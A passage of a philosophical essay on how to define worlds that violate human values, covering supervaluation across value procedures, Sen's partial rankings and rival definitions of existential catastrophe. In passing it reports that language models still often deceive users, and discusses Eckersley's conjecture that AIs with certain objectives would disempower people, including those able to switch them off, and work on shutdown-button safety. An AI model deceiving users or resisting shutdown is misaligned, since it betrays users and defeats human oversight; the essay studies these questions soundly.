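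Street's solution is constructivism, the view that moral facts are whatever a certain procedure would construct from the moral attitudes people actually have. Whether a world is terrible would then depend on a procedure, much as Armstrong claims. But Dale and Saad argue that constructivism may not escape the debunking arguments. The claim that moral facts depend on people's attitudes is supposed to hold regardless of those attitudes, so evolution could have misled people about it too. People also can't justify constructivism just by saying that realism makes alignment intractable, since that wouldn't show that realism is false.

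These arguments are extremely controversial. Dale and Saad think the sweeping ones are arguably the least plausible, because rejecting such an argument may be more sensible than overhauling most of one's beliefs. They add that an argument might show only that people's values are slightly off, in which case an AI aligned with those values would miss the best outcome but still produce a tolerable one. A realist who accepts this can trust the common horror of torture without first naming a procedure, but should be less confident about any detailed ranking of good futures.

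### Recognising what nobody can define

People can refer to something before they have a theory of it. They talked about water for thousands of years before anyone knew it was H₂O, but they were referring to H₂O all along. Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam made this kind of argument famous in the philosophy of language. In the same way, "our values" might refer to whatever in people makes them recoil from torture and care for their children. A procedure for establishing those values would come later, as a theory of what the phrase already referred to.

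This works only if there is a single thing to refer to. "Jade" turned out to cover two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite, and chemistry alone couldn't settle whether to keep using one word for both. "Our values" may also cover several things, such as what people feel and what they would endorse on reflection. When these differ, someone has to decide which counts. But a brick was never jade, whichever mineral the word stood for, and some worlds may likewise be terrible whatever "our values" refers to.

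Armstrong and Mindermann rely on this kind of recognition themselves. They call a planner and reward function "reasonable" if the pair agrees with human judgements about rationality, and they say that a formal definition of "reasonable" would probably solve the whole problem. People can see that the reversed reading of Ruth is mad without such a definition. They also test procedures against clear cases, as Arbital does with the paperclips, and a verdict used to reject a procedure can't have come from that procedure.

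Armstrong could reply that the verdict came from another procedure, one that people follow but can't state. A reader of his post said he knew some works of art were bad but couldn't explain why in formal language, and Armstrong answered that this was just what he feared. Scoring each world by how people react to a description of it is also a value procedure, though a crude one. But if every habit of judgement counts as a procedure, the claim that hellworlds depend on procedures means only that someone must be able to judge them. That is true of most things people talk about, and it doesn't imply that designers must settle how to establish human values before they can rule out the worst worlds.

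Judging a world without a stated procedure works best when the world is made of familiar things, which is why torture is easier to judge than a change to every human mind. Most people would condemn a world with such a change at first sight, but they might be wrong.

### A concept that other minds might share

If very different minds all arrived at the same concept of good, nobody would have to choose a procedure to define it, just as nobody has to choose what a circle is. In *Dialogue*, an unedited online exchange from 2026, a researcher who goes by davidad defends the idea that good is a "natural abstraction", roughly a concept that many kinds of mind would find useful for understanding the world. He thinks that at some point between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, large language models stopped merely mirroring human values and grasped what it means to be good. He thinks this happened because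 the most efficient way to acquire strategic abilities involves learning nearly all human concepts and making them more coherent.

The other participant doesn't believe that humans or language models have discovered any such concept. On this view, people reason best about morality close to their regular experience, and outside it both their intuitions and moral systems fail massively. Language models do even worse, giving contradictory answers depending on the prompt. The two soon disagree about a real case, abortion. Davidad says it has almost no moral weight in the first few weeks of pregnancy and extremely severe weight once the fetus could survive outside the womb. His opponent doubts that viability can matter so much, since most babies couldn't survive without their parents either.

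Davidad's evidence is thin. His confidence returned largely through talking to language models about the question, and he accepts that some people should find this very suspicious. He says that question-and-answer benchmarks can't capture the concept at all, and he grants that the models still often try to deceive their users. The models' agreement is also hard to treat as independent evidence, because they learn from human writing. Their agreement with people, or with each other, doesn't show that minds with a different origin would agree. Even if davidad is right, a world could be good in his sense and still violate human values, because he distinguishes being good from mirroring those values.

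Still, abortion is a hard case. The other participant accepts that people can reason about things close to their regular experience, and pain is very close to it.

### Why improve on what people want?

The philosopher David Enoch asked in *Why Idealize?* (2005) what could justify replacing actual desires with improved ones, as extrapolation does. He was criticising theories that define a person's good by such improved desires. Sobel's *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009) quotes his main illustration. People who want to know the time have a reason to keep their watch battery charged, because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, they would have no such reason, because any reading would be correct.

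The same dilemma applies to procedures for establishing human values. If people trust informed wishes more than ignorant ones because informed wishes more accurately reflect what is good, then what is good doesn't depend on the procedure, and Armstrong is wrong to say that it must come from one. But if the procedure itself determines what is good, it is unclear why anyone should improve people's wishes before using them in the procedure.

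Enoch considers several answers. One is that improved desires give more plausible verdicts, but he thinks a theory needs more support than that, because people could construct many theories that give the right verdicts. The philosopher David Lewis suggested another, that people already trust their desires more when they can fully imagine the options. Enoch replies that people trust those desires more because they believe, perhaps falsely, in values that exist independently of their desires. He concedes that his objection doesn't work against someone who openly proposes to revise the ordinary idea of value. Armstrong may be doing this, since he describes his synthesis as constructing a utility function rather than discovering one.

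Sobel argues instead that a procedure can track something independent without tracking what is good. He imagines a careful test of which flavour of ice cream someone likes best. The testers clean the person's palate between samples, make sure the person is equally hungry each time, and vary the order so that the taste of toothpaste doesn't always spoil the same flavour. They can do this without any view about which flavour should win. Their precautions give the taster an accurate impression of each flavour, and the taster's own liking determines the favourite.

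Sobel argues that full information does the same for desires in general. A woman may desperately want to marry her high-school sweetheart without knowing that they are incompatible. In a sense, she doesn't want the marriage as it would really be, because her desire depends on a false picture of it. If Sobel is right, a value procedure can track facts about what different worlds contain and what living in them would be like. Those facts are independent of the procedure, but they don't include verdicts on which worlds are terrible. Enoch replied in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, and the philosopher Dale Dorsey later argued that both critics and defenders had overlooked how much the roles of idealisation can differ.

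Sobel's defence covers only some of what an extrapolation does. It fits Yudkowsky's condition that people know more, but it fits less well with his conditions that they be more the people they wish they were and have grown up farther together. Those conditions change the person tasting the ice cream as well as what that person knows about it. Someone who relies on them still has to answer Enoch's objection, perhaps by appealing to people's own wishes about how to change.

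Accurate information may also be impossible to provide. Sobel acknowledges that it is difficult to compare all of one's possible first kisses, since after many kisses nobody can experience another as a first. Comparing entire histories of the world would be even harder. Painless extinction is an especially difficult case, because nobody would be left to experience anything afterward. People who dread it must be responding to something other than what living through it would be like.

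### Where a choice is still needed

Armstrong's argument is strongest for worlds like the one with the disputed alteration. Even if everyone knew exactly what the alteration would do to human minds, humanity would still be evenly split. An AI couldn't learn whether it violates human values by watching people more closely, so someone has to decide, and another reasonable person might decide differently.

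Hidden torture is different. Once people have found the victims and know that they can suffer, they can tell that the world is terrible without first settling how to establish human values. They would reject any procedure that approved of such a world.

Almost everyone would call painless extinction a catastrophe, but it is acceptable under the procedure based only on suffering. People who reject the procedure for this reason are treating extinction as a clear case of catastrophe, which a defender of the procedure would deny. Anyone who defines catastrophe by its clear cases therefore needs a way to tell which cases are clear. One natural test is whether they are unacceptable under every admissible procedure.

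## Worlds that every procedure condemns

People who disagree about which value procedure is right may still agree about some worlds, because those worlds score badly under all the reasonable procedures. Let A be the set of admissible procedures, and say that a procedure condemns a world if it scores that world below its threshold. A world w is then

- a definite violation of human values if V_P(w) < t_P for every P in A;
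- definitely not a violation if V_P(w) ≥ t_P for every P in A;
- undecided if some procedures in A condemn it and others don't.

This is close to Armstrong's idea of an AI that lists the plausible formalisations for and against calling a world a hellworld. For a definite violation, the list against is empty.

All three procedures (invariants, synthesis and extrapolation) condemn painless extinction and hidden torture in the invented scores for the five test worlds, so these two worlds are definite violations. Only invariants condemn the conditioned society and the unfamiliar world, and only extrapolation condemns the disputed alteration, so these three worlds are undecided. None of the five is definitely acceptable.

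### Vague words

The logic of this definition comes from the study of vague words such as "bald". In *Vagueness, Truth and Logic* (1975), the philosopher Kit Fine proposed that a vague sentence is true if it is true under every admissible way of making its words completely precise. If Herbert is a borderline case, "Herbert is bald" is true under some precise meanings of "bald" and false under others, so it is neither true nor false. This approach is called supervaluation. The definition above replaces "bald" with "a violation of human values", and the precise meanings with value procedures.

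Supervaluation explains how a world can definitely be a violation even though nobody knows where violations begin. A series of worlds might start with a pleasant one and add one tortured simulated person at a time. One procedure might condemn every world with more than a thousand victims, and another only those with more than a million. Every world with more than a million victims is then definitely a violation, although no world is definitely the first violation.

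Fine also wanted to capture logical connections between borderline cases. Suppose a blob of colour is on the border between pink and red. It is unsettled whether the blob is pink and unsettled whether it is red, but it is false that the blob is both, because no admissible way of drawing the line puts one blob on both sides. Anyone who labels both claims "indefinite" and works only from the labels will miss this.

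Undecided worlds can be connected in a similar way. The conditioned society originally scored −20 under synthesis, but a meta-preference for freedom over comfort lowered its score to −51.2. With the lower score, invariants and synthesis condemn the conditioned society, while extrapolation condemns the disputed alteration. Neither world is a definite violation, but each procedure condemns one of the two. Suppose an AI has a plan with an even chance of producing either world. If it checks the worlds one at a time, it will find no definite violation and may go ahead, although under every procedure the plan has a fifty per cent chance of ending in a violation. An AI using this definition therefore has to check whole plans as well as single worlds.

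But agreement about plans can be misleading. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) describes two politicians who reach the same verdict on a reform only because they differ in their tastes and their beliefs, which it calls "spurious unanimity". Suppose one adviser judges by invariants and expects a plan to produce the conditioned society, while another judges by extrapolation and expects it to produce the disputed alteration. Both oppose the plan, but if they shared a forecast, one of them would drop the objection. The paper proposes counting agreement only where there is no disagreement in tastes. The problem doesn't arise for single worlds, because a world is a complete history and leaves nothing to forecast.

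A world that is terrible in every reasonable sense of "human values" is worth avoiding, whether or not the sentence "this world violates human values" is strictly true. Some philosophers doubt that supervaluation gives a good account of truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* reports an objection to treating vagueness as a kind of ambiguity, that an ambiguous statement isn't true just because it would be true however one disambiguated it. Likewise, "this world violates human values" may have no truth value until the speaker chooses a meaning.

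### Ranking worlds without an ideal

In *Reason and Justice*, the economist Amartya Sen (2016) makes a similar argument in political philosophy. He would begin with clear injustices that people can agree to remove, rather than with a description of a perfectly just society, as many theories of justice do. Adam Smith and Mary Wollstonecraft both argued for abolishing slavery, and they could firmly agree on that even though, as Sen imagines, Smith would have given markets a larger place in the society that followed. In her review essay *Sen on Justice and Rights*, Kamm reports Sen's analogy that nobody needs to know what the perfect picture would be to judge whether a particular Picasso is worse than a particular Van Gogh.

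Sen argues that a ranking can be useful even if it leaves some pairs of options unranked. In his example, Ashraf can prevent either the destruction of the historic city of Nineveh, in which nobody would be killed, or the murder of a thousand people elsewhere, but not both. Ashraf may reason as carefully as anyone could and still find that neither outcome is at least as good as the other. Yet he can be certain that either is better than the destruction of the whole of Iraq. Sen calls an option optimal if it is at least as good as every other, and maximal if no other is better. Both of Ashraf's options are maximal but not optimal, and he can reasonably choose either.

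The five test worlds have the same structure if one world ranks above another only when all three original procedures rank it higher. The conditioned society, the disputed alteration and the unfamiliar world are then unranked against each other, but each ranks above painless extinction, which ranks above hidden torture. An AI with all five to choose from could rule out extinction and torture without using a threshold. This ranking isn't enough to define a catastrophe, though, because even a splendid future ranks below the same future with slightly better coffee. People still need a threshold or a benchmark world to separate catastrophes from disappointments.

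Sen also distinguishes gaps that more information or reflection could close from gaps that remain after the reasoning is complete. The gap over the unfamiliar world may be the first kind, since people might come to agree about that world after studying it. The gap over the disputed alteration looks more permanent, because each half of humanity already understands what the other half thinks. An AI that postpones its decision might learn something useful about the unfamiliar world, but waiting is unlikely to settle the dispute over the alteration.

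### What one more procedure can do

Admitting another procedure can never create a definite violation, but it can easily remove one. If D(A) is the set of worlds that every procedure in A condemns, then adding a procedure Q gives

D(A ∪ {Q}) = D(A) ∩ {w : V_Q(w) < t_Q}.

Suppose Q prioritizes ending suffering. It scores painless extinction at +20, because nobody suffers afterwards, and hidden torture at −100. Extinction is now undecided, and only hidden torture remains a definite violation. If we then add a procedure that gives simulated minds no weight, it scores hidden torture at +30, because it counts only the pleasant life on the surface, and no definite violations are left.

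Changing the scores can have the same effect as adding procedures. With the original three procedures, halving every extrapolation score raises extinction from −70 to −35 and hidden torture from −95 to −47.5, which puts both above the threshold of −50.

| Procedures in the set | Definite violations |
|---|---|
| The original three | Painless extinction, hidden torture |
| The original three and one that puts the end of suffering first | Hidden torture |
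| Those four and one that gives simulated minds no weight | None |
| The original three, with extrapolation scores halved | None |

The mistake was to leave the threshold at −50 when it should have moved to −25 with the scores. But correcting it requires knowing where the threshold belongs on each scale. Using −50 for every procedure assumes that they all share the same scale.

Such a scale may not exist. Eckersley describes this as an "exchange rate problem" for people who try to combine total wellbeing with average wellbeing. An exchange rate between the two might seem sensible for the world's present population. But if a new technology allowed a much larger population, the total might grow so much that the average hardly affected the result.

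A benchmark world avoids some of this trouble. Suppose people agree that a future counts as a violation if it is worse than one in which every generation lives through a plague as deadly as the Black Death. Each procedure scores both the benchmark and the future being judged, so halving all of a procedure's scores doesn't change its verdicts. People would still have to agree on the benchmark. And a procedure that prioritizes ending suffering would rank extinction above endless plague, so a benchmark can't settle the disagreement about extinction.

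### Majorities, weights and exclusions

Perhaps a violation shouldn't require unanimity. Four of the five procedures in the longest list condemn extinction, assuming that the one that ignores simulated minds still condemns the death of everyone else. Four also condemn hidden torture. If condemnation by at least three-quarters of the procedures were enough, both worlds would count as violations again.

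The result depends on how people count procedures. Someone could split the procedure that puts the end of suffering first into three versions that differ only in how they treat mild discomfort. Only four of the seven procedures, or 57 per cent, would then condemn extinction. A majority rule also loses some of the logic that made supervaluation attractive. With the original five procedures, extinction and hidden torture each count as a violation under a three-quarters rule, but only three of the five procedures condemn both.

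Weighting the procedures deals with the splitting, because three versions of one procedure can share its weight. *Accounting for Context* (2026) represents uncertainty about which ethical theory an AI should use by giving each theory a "moral credence", and extends standard decision theory to include these credences. Procedures for establishing values could be given credences too, and a world might count as a violation if the procedures that condemn it had, say, nine-tenths of the total credence.

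It is safer to add up the weights of the verdicts than to average the scores. Suppose the procedure that puts the end of suffering first has a weight of only 0.01 but gives extinction a score of +10,000, because it prevents all future suffering. If the other procedures average −80, the weighted average is

0.99 × (−80) + 0.01 × 10,000 = +20.8.

A procedure that people think is almost certainly wrong has determined the result only because its scores are so large. If only verdicts count, 99 per cent of the weight is against extinction, however large the dissenting score is. This doesn't settle where the weights come from. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) includes a ranking of moral theories in its formal definition of a planning problem. But someone who doesn't know how much weight to give the end of suffering probably won't know where to rank it either.

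The most direct response is to exclude the troublesome procedures. But if people exclude one because it approves of extinction, they can't then cite the agreement of the rest as evidence that extinction is terrible, because they used that verdict to choose the procedures.

A better reason to exclude the procedure based on suffering is that it isn't a reasonable reading of human values. People plainly care about more than avoiding pain. They run marathons, have children and stay up with dying friends, knowing that these things will hurt. A procedure that treats all of this as a mistake may express a serious moral theory, but it describes people's values poorly. This argument doesn't rely on a prior judgment about extinction, though it won't persuade anyone who thinks people would give up their other goals on reflection.

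The procedure that gives simulated minds no weight is harder to exclude. Many people might doubt that a computer program could feel anything, and a procedure that corrects factual errors will remove that doubt if it is mistaken. But some people may care only about biological humans even when they know that the simulated victims suffer, and a procedure based on their values would be a fair reading of what they care about. Hidden torture is therefore a definite violation only if such people are rare enough to be outvoted under an admissible procedure, or if humanity's values include some commitment that their indifference violates.

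### Is choosing the set a procedure too?

In a formal sense, it is. For each world, take the margin by which every procedure scores it above or below the threshold, and keep the most favourable margin:

V_A(w) = max over P in A of (V_P(w) − t_P).

A world is a definite violation exactly when V_A(w) is negative. For extinction, the margins are −40, −30 and −20, so V_A is −20. For the conditioned society, with its original scores, they are −10, +30 and +20, so V_A is +30. The rule uses facts about people to score possible worlds, which is all that a value procedure has to do. Armstrong could therefore say that looking for agreement between procedures is itself an unusually lenient value procedure.

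Nor can people escape the choice by refusing to commit to a single set. "Admissible" is itself vague. Fine treats the notion as primitive in his official theory, and he discusses the possibility that it is vague as well. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of twilight, which is borderline between day and night but has no clear beginning of its own. Suppose people disagree about whether the admissible set is A₁ or A₂, and decide to condemn only the worlds that are definite violations under both. These are the worlds that every procedure in either set condemns, so

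D(A₁) ∩ D(A₂) = D(A₁ ∪ A₂).

Being cautious about which procedures to include produces a larger set, with the same number of definite violations or fewer. Repeating this step for every set that anyone proposes could leave no definite violations.

Still, people can agree on a set of procedures without agreeing on which is best. Someone who believes in extrapolation and someone who believes in synthesis can each accept the other's view as reasonable. They only have to settle which readings of human values are too far-fetched to count. That choice affects the verdict on extinction, but it is a much smaller one than choosing a single procedure.

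### Acting when the verdict is undecided

Eckersley thinks that AI systems making high-stakes decisions should be uncertain about their objectives even if they know all the relevant facts. His argument relies on impossibility theorems about populations, many of them by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius. One of the simplest involves four worlds.

1. A million people all have wonderful lives.
2. The same people are slightly better off, and a vast number of others have lives barely worth living.
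3. As many people as in the second world are all equally well off, just above the level of its poorest.
4. Everyone in the third world is slightly better off, though their lives are still barely worth living.

The second world seems at least as good as the first because everyone in the first gains and the new lives are worth living. The third seems at least as good as the second because it removes an enormous inequality. The vast majority gain a little, and only the original million lose, though they lose a great deal.

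The fourth world is better than the third because everyone gains, so it should also be better than the first. But many people also think that some world of wonderful lives is at least as good as any world, however large, in which all lives are barely worth living. If the first world is such a world of wonderful lives, the principles contradict each other.

Every complete ranking of the four worlds breaks at least one of the four principles. Eckersley considers two ways for an AI to handle this. It can leave some comparisons open, but it must then leave at least two open, because any three of the principles together imply that the fourth is false. Or it can assign probabilities to several complete rankings. The probabilities of breaking each principle then add up to at least 1, so at least one of them must be 1/4 or more. For a cycle of n principles, the bound is 1/n. The first option corresponds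 to using only the unanimous verdicts of a set of procedures, and the second to giving the procedures weights.

Nobody in the four worlds has a bad life, so an AI that can't rank them could still rank a world with hidden torture below all four. Eckersley's theorems are a reason to expect undecided cases, but they don't show that the worst worlds are among those cases.

It is less clear what an AI should do when it is undecided. Eckersley suggests it could do nothing, ask for human supervision, choose at random, treat the options as equally good, search for a clearly better one or do research to break the tie. He admits none of these is ideal. Spizzirri objects that the final choice requires a hidden weighting, an arbitrary tie-break or a human decision, and that people can't decide every case. Sen would accept the arbitrary choice. He says Buridan's ass, which starved because it couldn't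 work out which of two haystacks was better, should have eaten from either. But either haystack would have fed the ass, whereas some reasonable procedure condemns an undecided world.

A more cautious AI could accept only worlds that are definitely not violations. Adding procedures would then make it stricter, since each one can rule out more worlds. None of the five test worlds would pass. If one procedure condemned every future containing serious suffering, the AI might have to reject every realistic future with people in it, while the other procedures ruled out extinction. It would then have no acceptable option, including doing nothing, since that also leads to some future.

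An AI may also have trouble learning which cases are undecided. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) points out that data about people's behaviour rarely distinguish options that can't be compared from options that are equally good or that people are unsure about. Going to Lisbon instead of Barcelona doesn't show that someone preferred Lisbon. An AI trained on many such choices could learn a complete ranking that nobody holds.

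Eckersley hopes that uncertainty would make powerful AI systems less dangerous. He conjectures that an AI whose objectives are certain and open-ended will almost always try to disempower others, and that one with uncertain objectives won't do so unless those others probably threaten a wide range of objectives. He doesn't prove either conjecture. The exception in the second is large, because people who can switch an AI off threaten nearly any objective it might have.

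Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, study how to build an AI that shuts down when someone presses its shutdown button, neither causes nor prevents the pressing, and otherwise does its job well. They argue that to solve this problem, and the problem of helping a person whose goals it must learn, an AI must be able to handle uncertainty, gaps in its preferences, and preferences in which no amount of one good makes up for the loss of another. Their claim that a safe AI needs such gaps is weaker than Eckersley's conjecture that uncertainty would usually be enough to stop an AI from disempowering people.

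## Existential catastrophe as extinction, lost potential or lost expected value

Philosophers who study threats to the whole of humanity have their own term for the worst outcomes. In the early 2000s Nick Bostrom introduced the idea of an existential risk, which is the risk of an existential catastrophe. There are several definitions of what that is:

- The simplest is human extinction. Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, phrase it as "an event which causes the end of existence of our descendants".
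- Bostrom's best-known definition covers "the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life" and also "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, shortens this to the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.
- Cotton-Barratt and Ord prefer "an event which causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value". Expected value is the average value of the possible futures, weighted by how probable each one is.
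- Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, surveys the options and settles on an event that causes a permanent loss of most of the value that people could expect from humanity's future.

The extinction definition mentions no values, but each of the others contains a word that someone has to interpret, such as "desirable", "potential" or "value". Cotton-Barratt and Ord use "value" for whatever people care about and want in the world, so nobody can apply their definition without a value procedure. An existential catastrophe is an event that worsens humanity's prospects, whereas a violation of human values is a whole world with a low score, so one can occur without the other.

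### The regime and the eruption

Cotton-Barratt and Ord test the definitions on an example. A totalitarian regime takes control of the Earth and uses mass surveillance to prevent any rebellion, leaving no chance of escape. It lasts for thousands of years, until a supervolcano throws up so much ash that nobody can farm for decades and everyone dies. Under the extinction definition, the catastrophe is the eruption. But once the regime is secure, something is bound to kill everyone eventually, and the worst of the damage comes thousands of years before the eruption. Bostrom's definition dates the catastrophe to the takeover, which permanently destroys humanity's potential.

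Bostrom's definition is harder to apply if humanity has a slight chance of escaping the takeover. If people do escape, the loss wasn't permanent, so it seems odd to call the takeover an existential catastrophe. Yet people had the same reasons to prevent it as any other existential catastrophe. Cotton-Barratt and Ord conclude that potential comes in degrees, so they turn to expected value.

Suppose that before the takeover humanity has a 50 per cent chance of a future worth 100, and otherwise gets a future worth nothing. The expected value is 0.5 × 100 = 50. The regime cuts the chance to 2 per cent, so the expected value falls to 2, and the share lost is

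(50 − 2) / 50 = 96 per cent.

The first catastrophe need not have killed anyone. If an eruption later destroys the remaining expected value of 2, that is a second catastrophe under Cotton-Barratt and Ord's definition, because humanity has lost all the value it could still expect. If people escape instead, expected value rises sharply, and they call this an existential eucatastrophe.

This calculation gives life under the regime a value of zero. A procedure that cares a great deal about freedom might score it at −10, and the expected value after the takeover would then be

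0.02 × 100 + 0.98 × (−10) = −7.8.

If extinction has a value of zero and the future under the regime would have been worse than that, the eruption that kills everyone makes things better. Under the extinction definition, the eruption is still the catastrophe, however badly the regime treated people.

### Which successors count

Applying the extinction definition requires only checking whether anyone is left, without ranking futures. Cotton-Barratt and Ord like this simplicity and recommend speaking of extinction risk wherever that is enough. But of the five test worlds, the definition clearly picks out only painless extinction. In the world of hidden torture, everyone on the surface may be healthy, and the conditioned society may have an enormous population.

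If extinction means the end of the human species, the definition also counts some seemingly harmless futures as catastrophes. Torres (2015), in *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, imagines that over millions of years natural selection turns humans into a new species, *Gedanken experimentus*, which is wiser, fitter, more intelligent and more altruistic. *Homo sapiens* no longer exists, so the change counts as a catastrophe even though people might welcome it. Torres calls this the Problem of Good Extinction.

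Cotton-Barratt and Ord avoid the problem by referring to descendants. Greaves considers a broader wording, "the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life". This includes successors that people build rather than give birth to, and successors living on other planets. She includes "premature" because the heat death of the universe will eventually end humanity anyway.

Under the broader wording, a much worse case would not count as extinction. Torres imagines that someone uploads the mind of a religious extremist to a supercomputer, where it makes copies of itself that become far cleverer than any human. The copies quickly destroy humanity, then colonise the cosmos and live happily from then on, so intelligent life from Earth survives. Torres calls this the Problem of Bad Extinction, and tentatively proposes to define the group at risk as the current population or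 any future population that we care about. That definition gives the right answer about both *Gedanken experimentus* and the extremists, but only because it depends on which successors people value.

Greaves's wording already depended on values, though less openly. She chooses intelligence and sentience because she thinks they make humans morally special. Even with these criteria, it can be unclear which beings count. Torres asks whether it would be an existential catastrophe if a volcanic winter killed all humans but left chimpanzees, who are surely intelligent to some degree.

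People also disagree about why extinction would be bad. *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (Torres, 2025) distinguishes the process of going extinct from the condition of being extinct. On "equivalence views", only the process can be bad, because of the suffering it causes or the lives it cuts short. On "further-loss views", the condition is bad as well, perhaps because it rules out vast numbers of happy lives. Pro-extinctionists think it would be better if humanity no longer existed, though most would condemn killing people to bring that about.

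Suppose everyone freely decides not to have children. Someone with an equivalence view sees nothing bad in this, while the utilitarian philosopher Henry Sidgwick thought it would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes". People disagree less about killing everyone painlessly, because even on an equivalence view it is bad to cut short the lives of people who wanted to go on living. Checking whether anyone survives gives the same result in both cases.

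### How much was there to lose?

Greaves considers what "potential" could mean. If it is the value of the best future that is still possible, the regime with a slight chance of escape destroys no potential, since the future worth 100 remains possible. Even extinction might not destroy any, because a quantum fluctuation could in principle restore humanity atom for atom. Potential might instead be the value people could expect if humanity behaved as well as it could. This definition excludes many of the cases people fear most, such as permanent dictatorships, which are frightening because nobody expects humanity to behave so well. Greaves concludes that "potential" works best when it means expected value, and that it would be less confusing to say "expected value".

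Her preferred definition comes with a formula. Let E be the expected value of the future as things stand, E_C what it would be if event C happened, and E_X what it would be if humanity went extinct immediately and painlessly. Then C is an existential catastrophe if

E − E_C > α(E − E_X),

where α is a large fraction. Greaves suggests 90 per cent but thinks 50 would also be reasonable. With α at 0.9 and extinction worth zero, the takeover in the earlier example costs 48, which is more than 0.9 × 50 = 45, so it qualifies. Only differences between scores matter in this formula. Adding ten to every score therefore changes nothing, and nobody has to decide where zero lies.

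The formula uses extinction as its benchmark, and Greaves acknowledges that this works only if extinction would be enormously bad. With the procedure that values life under the regime at −10, E after the takeover is −7.8 and E_X is 0, so the right-hand side is 0.9 × (−7.8) = −7.02. A sneeze that has no effect on the future leaves the left-hand side at 0, which is greater than −7.02, so the sneeze counts as an existential catastrophe. Extinction makes the left-hand side −7.8, which is less than −7.02, so it doesn't count as one. Anyone who expects humanity's future to be worse than extinction needs a different benchmark, and Greaves leaves open what it should be.

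Expected value also depends on whose probabilities are used, which matters when people don't know all the relevant facts. In another of Greaves's examples, a dictatorship has taken over the world and a resistance movement hopes to overthrow it, but powerful AI has secretly made the regime permanent. Suppose people reasonably give themselves a 30 per cent chance of recovering a future worth 100. If they discover the truth, the expected value they assign to the future falls from 30 to 0. Yet it seems wrong to call the discovery a catastrophe, because they have only learned of one that had already happened.

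Greaves's solution is to ask what an event would cause and ignore what it would be evidence for, a method called counterfactual imaging. Finding out about the dictatorship's technology doesn't make the dictatorship any more permanent, so the expected value stays at 30 when she supposes only that the discovery takes place. Similarly, if torture has been hidden, the catastrophe doesn't occur on the day people find the victims, even if everyone had been optimistic until then.

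Someone could define existential catastrophe without probabilities by counting the value an event actually destroys. Greaves thinks this is reasonable but a little strange. Helping someone across the road might change which people are later born, and one of them might become a tyrant who rules the world forever. The helpful act would then be an existential catastrophe, even though nobody could have known it.

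Expected value has a different drawback for defining a terrible world. If humanity had only a 5 per cent chance of a good future before the takeover, the takeover reduces expected value by 60 per cent, from 5 to 2. With α at 0.9, it is then no longer an existential catastrophe. Greaves notes that an outcome that is already close to certain won't count as one, because it is nearly the status quo. But the people who live under the regime are no better off if their ancestors expected it. To judge whether a world is terrible, it makes more sense to look at how low its score is than at how far expected value fell.

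The word "permanent" in Greaves's definition excludes another kind of terrible history. She imagines a powerful sadist who creates an astronomical number of people in this century and tortures them all. The victims have no descendants, the sadist dies, and after 2200 things return to normal. The expected value lost could be as great as in extinction, but Greaves prefers to focus on more realistic cases, in which the damage lasts. That choice is sensible for someone who studies actual risks, but the sadist's history still goes against human values about as clearly as any could.

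*Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, raises the related concern that genocide isn't an existential risk under Bostrom's categories, because it supposedly affects one group of people and not humanity as a whole. Some atrocities fall outside the category because it is for events that ruin humanity's future.

### Whose idea of a good future?

Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, object that any definition based on lost value ties the study of catastrophe to a particular group's ethics. They think the field has mostly combined three views. Transhumanists see value in exploring posthuman forms of life. Total utilitarians want the greatest sum of well-being, which favours enormous populations. Strong longtermists hold that people may sometimes be obliged to choose whatever is best for the far future. Cremer and Kemp suspect that few people accept all three.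 In one survey they cite, fewer than a quarter of philosophers were consequentialists, and total utilitarians are only a fraction of those.

The charge is most convincing against Bostrom. His list of existential catastrophes includes failure to reach technological maturity, which he describes in terms of economic productivity and control over nature. Cremer and Kemp point out that a society that lived sustainably and fairly for a billion years without major technological progress would then count as an existential catastrophe, as would extinction in a nuclear war.

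Suppose humanity would otherwise be certain to settle the galaxy, and some event confines it to a sustainable life on Earth. A procedure that adds up happiness might score the galaxy at 100 and the Earth at 1, because so many more people could live in the galaxy. A procedure that gives most weight to fairness and peace might score them at 100 and 95. The event destroys 99 per cent of the value under the first procedure and 5 per cent under the second.

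Cotton-Barratt and Ord's definition doesn't favour either procedure, since it leaves "value" open. Cremer and Kemp think this neutrality can hide a writer's assumptions. For example, Ord's book defines potential abstractly, but its last chapter describes humanity spreading through space, and the book counts a permanent return to life without agriculture as a catastrophe. Torres noted in 2015 that an anarcho-primitivist might see a return to hunting and gathering as the fulfilment of life's potential, and that no facts settle the matter. Bostrom states his assumptions explicitly, so readers can at least reject them.

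Ord's plan for dealing with disagreement about humanity's potential is to first reduce existential risks to a minimum and then hold a "Long Reflection", a patient collective discussion of what that potential is. Cremer and Kemp object that nobody can know whether the risks to humanity's potential are low without knowing what that potential is. They also supply a good reply, which is that people who rank futures differently can still agree to prevent some catastrophes. Almost nobody would want to live through a nuclear winter, and an asteroid strike could rule out many plausibly good futures. Cremer and Kemp expect much less agreement about anything beyond extinction, because choosing between several plausibly good futures means choosing between conflicting values.

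They would therefore separate research on how likely extinction and global catastrophes are from the ethics of how bad they would be. Greaves, who discusses descriptive definitions in general, isn't convinced that they make disagreement easier to handle. If existential catastrophe means extinction, people with different values will agree on which events qualify but disagree about how bad they are. If it means an enormous loss of value, they will agree that it is terrible but disagree about which events qualify. She thinks neither kind of definition is clearly better for discussion.

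Still, Cremer and Kemp are right about one practical advantage. Someone can check a forecast of pandemic deaths without sharing the forecaster's ethics, but can't check a forecast of lost potential that way. Their broader complaint also has support within the field. In their *Statement on Pluralism in Existential Risk Studies*, researchers who attended a workshop in May 2023 supported more diverse methods and perspectives, and acknowledged that the field had not yet achieved this.

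### Futures that survive but fall short

In *Better Futures*, a series of essays from the research organisation Forethought, MacAskill (2025) considers how much value humanity could lose without going extinct. He distinguishes Surviving, the probability of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century, from Flourishing, the expected value of the future if humanity avoids that loss. He measures this value against the best feasible future, which is how things would turn out if they went exceptionally well.

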